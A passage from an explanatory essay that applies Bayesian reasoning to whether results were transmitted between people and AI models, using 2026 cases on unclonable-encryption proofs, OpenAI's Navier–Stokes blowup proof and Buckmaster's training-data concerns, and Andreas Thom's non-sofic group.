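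Even strong evidence that a model influenced a group may be weak evidence about any one member. In the science and technology podcasts, "delve" averaged 44 percent above the projection over the six months measured, so the excess share was 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or 31 percent. More than two-thirds of the episodes containing the word would probably have contained it anyway. In the biomedical abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as common as projected, so the excess share was 96 percent. Kobak and colleagues still say that their method can't identify which individual abstracts a model helped write, and it can't distinguish a word the model wrote from one the author had picked up.

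The average excess share over all 30 essays may also be wrong for each of them. Suppose that transport specialists wrote 10 of the essays and would have written 8 of those without models, while other writers wrote 20 and would have written 4 of those. The average is still 60 percent, but the excess share is 20 percent for the specialists and 80 percent for everyone else. If the columnist has covered buses for ten years, the specialists' figure is the better starting point.

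## Three cases from 2026 in which people and models reached the same result

Three real cases from 2026 are messier than the imaginary example of the bus columnist. In one, two groups of cryptographers got the same proof from the same model and submitted it within hours of each other. In each of the other two, OpenAI announced a result close to work that mathematicians had been developing with its tools.

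### Two cryptography papers, three hours apart

On 23 July 2026, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, sent a new proof about quantum encryption to his friend Yao-Ting Lin. Lin was in a meeting with his adviser, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he heard about another proof of the same result. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan submitted his paper that day, and that his submission and the one by Ananth and Amit Sahai of UCLA were about three hours apart. Both papers credited the central ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month.

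The question concerns unclonable encryption. Alice encrypts one bit, 0 or 1, in n qubits (quantum bits). A thief divides the encrypted message between Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate. Both then learn the key, and they win if both name the right bit. They can always win half the time, for instance by agreeing beforehand to say 0. Cryptographers wanted a scheme that Alice could carry out quickly and that would keep the chance of winning very close to one half. Earlier schemes were slow, gave weaker protection or needed extra assumptions.

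In both papers the key is a Pauli string, a list of n letters chosen from I, X, Y and Z. X, Y and Z stand for three standard measurements of a qubit, each with the result +1 or −1, and I means leaving that qubit alone. Alice prepares the qubits at random, except that the results of the measurements in the key must multiply to +1 if her bit is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. Anyone with the key can measure the qubits and multiply. If there are K possible keys, then

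P(Bob and Charlie are both right) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / K)

With 20 qubits and every string except the one that is all I's, Bob and Charlie win at most 50.05 percent of the time.

The proof is hard because Bob and Charlie can each do well separately. If the thief tosses a coin and sends the whole message to one of them, each is right three-quarters of the time, but they are both right at once only half the time. The proof therefore gives more weight to situations in which the two are likely to agree.

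*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical" apart from one lemma, an intermediate result that both need. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) shows that the keys also differed slightly.

| | Ragavan | Ananth and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Every string except all I's | Strings that begin with X or Y |
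| Number of keys | 4ⁿ − 1 | 4ⁿ / 2 |
| Most that Bob and Charlie can gain over one half | About 0.5 ÷ √(2ⁿ) | About 0.71 ÷ √(2ⁿ) |
| Proof of the lemma | From the signs that appear when two strings swap order | From the fact that different strings are orthogonal |
| Use of the model | Six rounds of conversation, with feedback | A UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions |

The formula above gives both limits once the number of keys is filled in, so the groups had proved two instances of one theorem.

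The match is partly explained by the problem itself. A scheme that Botteron and others had already published also used Pauli strings, but only sets in which swapping the order of any two strings flips the sign of their product. Such sets contain too few keys, because K has to be far larger than 2ⁿ. Anyone who wanted to strengthen that scheme had to drop the restriction, and using all the strings, or half of them, is a natural way to do so. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi had the same idea in May 2026 and describe it as their own, although they discussed other parts of their work with chatbots. So the rate at which specialists who know the earlier scheme reach this construction unaided can't be tiny. The proof is more distinctive, since Botteron and colleagues also studied the full set of strings but could establish only partial guarantees.

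The groups have since merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which includes both proofs of the lemma and describes the conversations that produced the results as "concurrent and independent". The people do seem to have worked independently. Ananth was already discussing his proof before Lin had looked at Ragavan's, and a group that copied the other's paper would have had little reason to prove the lemma differently. But both groups got the construction and the proof from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, so the idea came from the model in both cases. The second paper is therefore not independent evidence that researchers were already close to finding the proof.

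The second paper does give some evidence about the model rate. If the two successful attempts were the only ones anybody made, they rule out a rate below about 22 percent with 95 percent confidence, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. The rate could be much lower if other people at the talk asked the same model, got nothing and published nothing, which may have happened.

Ragavan's part in the discovery is harder to judge. In the early rounds, the model's agents proved only that Bob and Charlie's chance was below certain constants greater than one half. He pushed them to look for a proof that used simple spectral bounds, which limit how much a matrix can stretch a vector, and they found one in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai reached almost the same proof by a different procedure. This suggests that finding the proof didn't depend on Ragavan's hint, unless Ananth and Sahai or their system gave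 a similar one.

The three-hour gap means little, because both groups had a newly released model and a question from the same month. Ananth told Hall that researchers who hear of an open problem now start by checking whether GPT can solve it. Each group also had a reason to post quickly once it heard about the other.

The complete logs of both efforts would resolve most of the remaining questions by showing when the Pauli strings first appeared in each run, whether the run had already found the earlier scheme in the literature, and what the researchers had suggested by then. Giving the model the speaker's original question another fifty times would measure the model rate directly.

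### Navier–Stokes and the drafts in Codex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians asked whether a flow that starts out smooth can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

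About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved blowups for three simpler sets of equations. One set was the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

| Date in 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain an Euler blowup with a smooth force, after about a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex | |
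| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that two Millennium problems have fallen and starts work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | | Its agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster learns of OpenAI's proof in a call | Finishes the Lean verification and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish their results, with a statement by Buckmaster | |
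| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

Buckmaster gave three reasons for concern. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. They had chosen a line of attack that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing, and he didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. And OpenAI had started only after hearing of their progress. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* recounts that he asked whether the model had trained on their sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that it did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

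OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck said the team knew too little fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics.

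Brown's and Bubeck's statements are about what people and agents could see during the effort, while the admission is about what the model may have learned beforehand. A firmer denial would answer Buckmaster's second question only if it covered training as well as access and explained what OpenAI had checked.

Charles Fefferman's official statement of the Navier-Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts, while C and D require a proof of breakdown and allow a smooth force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced route a controversial loophole. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, stresses that it is part of the official formulation. Either way, the option was in a public document that anyone attempting the prize would read.

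If 5 percent of specialists would choose a forced route on their own, and anyone who had read the pair's drafts would certainly choose one, the match appears to have a likelihood ratio of 20. But OpenAI says it gave each version of the problem to separate groups of agents. If so, some of its agents would have worked on a forced blowup with or without the drafts, and the ratio is 1. Buckmaster recalls hearing during the call that the work had started on the unforced problem. If the forced versions came later, the ratio depends on what prompted the change.

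Both teams relied heavily on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two mathematicians build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them so that the total blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize rules exclude. Anyone who read their papers could see that the next step was to make the total force smooth.

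Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei P. (2026) acknowledge in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* that they adapt the earlier techniques to flow through porous material. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's paper also places its construction in the line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web. Suppose that 60 percent of agents who set out to build a forced blowup would use the layered method after reading the published papers, and 90 percent would if they also had the drafts. A match in method would then be only 1.5 times as likely with the drafts as without them.

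OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem, but their solution uses no force, while the pair's result needs one. A model that had learned from the pair's drafts would have been more likely to produce the forced version, so this difference is evidence against a leak. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the approaches "appear to be different". That description fits the Euler results best, because Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

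*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 27 November 2026) removes three stages of OpenAI's argument: the main pulse, the steepening and the waiting. These stages are arbitrary features, since the proof works without them. If the pair's drafts contained a waiting stage that did the same job in the same place, it would be much better evidence of a leak than the layers are.

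Lei and Ren also replace an infinite sum of successive corrections with a finite construction. The pair's proofs use high-order corrections too, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026). The two efforts therefore share a feature that turned out to be unnecessary, but the match is weak because mathematicians routinely add corrections to turn an approximate solution into an exact one.

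Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate these probabilities well, but ranges show how uncertain the answer is. If the prior probability that the drafts influenced the model is between 1 and 20 percent, and the combined likelihood ratio is between 0.3 and 3, then the posterior probability is between 0.3 and 43 percent. The mathematics published so far is therefore not enough to justify an accusation or to clear the company.

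TNW lists three records that could be more informative: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. The plan matters because OpenAI by default doesn't train on business customers' data, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. If the pair's accounts were exempt and OpenAI honoured the exemption, their drafts did not reach the model through training. If the accounts were not exempt, OpenAI could search its training data for sentences from the drafts, since removing a user's name doesn't remove the mathematics. Summaries or synthetic examples derived from the drafts would be harder to find.

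### What a rumour gives away

Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the Millennium problems because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one. The rumours were wrong, since the pair had solved the forced Euler problem and had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. But the rumours led OpenAI, which had a powerful new model, to think the attempt might be worth several million dollars.

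Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to find it using agents. Searchers ordinarily don't know whether there is anything to find, and the rumour removes part of that doubt.

Suppose that in any given week OpenAI had a 1 percent chance of making a serious attempt on Navier–Stokes, and that an attempt had a 30 percent chance of success. The chance of a proof in the week after the pair's breakthrough became known would then be 0.3 percent. If a rumour made OpenAI certain to try, the chance would rise to 30 percent, a hundred times higher, even though the rumour contained no mathematics.

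This largely explains the timing that troubled Buckmaster. A proof within days of his own result would be a remarkable coincidence if OpenAI had heard nothing. But it had heard the rumour and acted on it, which, in Reichenbach's terms, screens off the timing from the leak. A proof that week was about as likely with a leak as without one, except to the extent that the drafts would have sped up the work.

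A more specific rumour can save a lot of work. Six Millennium problems were open, and Navier–Stokes came in four versions. If a company divides its effort evenly among the problems and then among the versions, 1/24 of it goes to version C. A tip that the solution was a forced blowup in open space, which is version C, would let the company put all its effort there, 24 times as much. OpenAI says it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because they had just solved Euler, which took about 50 hours. During the same days, Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee and Buckmaster wrote to one of its mathematicians, without naming the problem. Dated prompts would show whether the move followed the Euler proof or a conversation.

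The rumour also shows that a result can depend on other people's work without using their ideas. By OpenAI's own account, it would not have started on 1 September without the news about the pair, so its proof that week depended on their work even if none of their ideas reached the model. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* presents the same route and the late start as two parts of one complaint, but the late start is established and is almost no evidence of where the route came from.

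### The first non-sofic group and Andreas Thom's chats

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI said that its model Astra had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had spent months using ChatGPT with a colleague to extend his earlier work with Gabor Kun.

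According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom asked OpenAI shortly after the announcement whether those chats had entered its training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. An OpenAI researcher answered in one line that this had not happened. After the Navier–Stokes statement in September, Thom argued that the answer covered only direct access. He has not claimed to have proof, but he asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. The company had not responded publicly by 10 September.

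Thom was also surprised that Astra took the route he had taken with Kun, since most researchers favoured methods based on quantum games. Suppose that 10 percent of specialists would choose his route unaided, and that anyone who had seen the chats would always choose it. If a person took that route, the likelihood ratio in favour of their having seen the chats would be 10. But a model doesn't have to follow the majority of researchers, and OpenAI can have many agents try the unpopular approaches too. If half of such efforts would end on his route without the chats, the ratio falls to 2.

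OpenAI also announced only a proof that worked. If Thom's route is the only one that leads to a non-sofic group, every successful search will follow it, whether or not the model has seen his chats. The chats could still have made success more likely or faster, but we couldn't tell that from the route the model took.

Anything Thom and Kun had already published is a common source, so the useful comparison is between Astra's proof and the parts of the chats that went beyond that work. A step that appears in both, but that the proof didn't need, would be stronger evidence of a leak than a shared general approach.

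The dates of Thom's chats could narrow the question. He switched off model training in his settings on 29 June. If OpenAI honoured the setting, a step that he first typed in July can't have reached Astra through training on his chats, but an earlier one could have. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to show what it checked before it sent the one-line answer, whether the earlier chats were in Astra's training data, and which routes the model tried first.

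### When the suspected source is the user

Bayes' rule works the same way in either direction, but the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio now describe a model instead of a person. A common source still makes a match weaker evidence, arbitrary details still count for more than forced ones, and a wide search will still turn up coincidences.

| | Did the writer get it from a model? | Did the model get it from a user? |
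|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match without transmission | How often people state the idea unaided | How often the model produces it without the user's text |
| Chance of a match with transmission | The model rate, times the chance that the idea survives retelling | How often the model produces it after training on the user's text |
| Who holds the main records | The writer | The company |
| What the dates must show | The model answered before the person wrote | The user's text existed before training or the search ended |

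The chance of a match given transmission is the easiest to overestimate. A columnist who has just read a chatbot's reply may well repeat its main argument, but a draft that appears once in an enormous training set may change a model's later output very little. If training on the Codex drafts raised the chance of the layered method from 60 to 63 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.05. The resemblance between the proofs would then be almost no evidence that OpenAI had trained on Buckmaster's drafts, even if he was right to suspect it.

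Dates are less helpful here than with a finished model, because OpenAI began training its new model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, continued training it during the search, and gave the agents a further-trained version partway through. The model therefore has no early training cutoff that would rule out the drafts as a source.

The company also holds the evidence. *your data never left your computer* (2026) emphasizes that Buckmaster had to ask what had happened to his sessions. Although a columnist can publish her chat log, a user cannot inspect a company's training data. Questioning the model is no substitute, because its answer is newly generated text and training leaves no record of which documents produced which change. People's memories of where they got an idea, by contrast, were still some evidence of its origin after a week.

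AI companies have so many users that, by chance, some will see a company announce a result that matches their unpublished work. If 20,000 research groups discuss unpublished results with a company's model in a year, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing the company announce the same result from separate work, about ten groups will have reason to suspect a leak even though there was none. Each will have genuine chat logs from before the announcement.

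A company can run a model again under different conditions, which is impossible with a person such as the columnist. OpenAI could take a version of its model from before the pair's drafts existed, give it version C and the same stored copy of the web, and record which method its agents try first. Willison estimates that the output of the whole effort would cost about $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, but testing only the choice of method would cost far less because the agents would not have to finish the proof. If the older version chose layers in 60 runs out of 100 and the newer one in 63, the drafts would have made little difference to the route. OpenAI would have to find out what the newer version had learned in between if the counts were instead 5 and 60.
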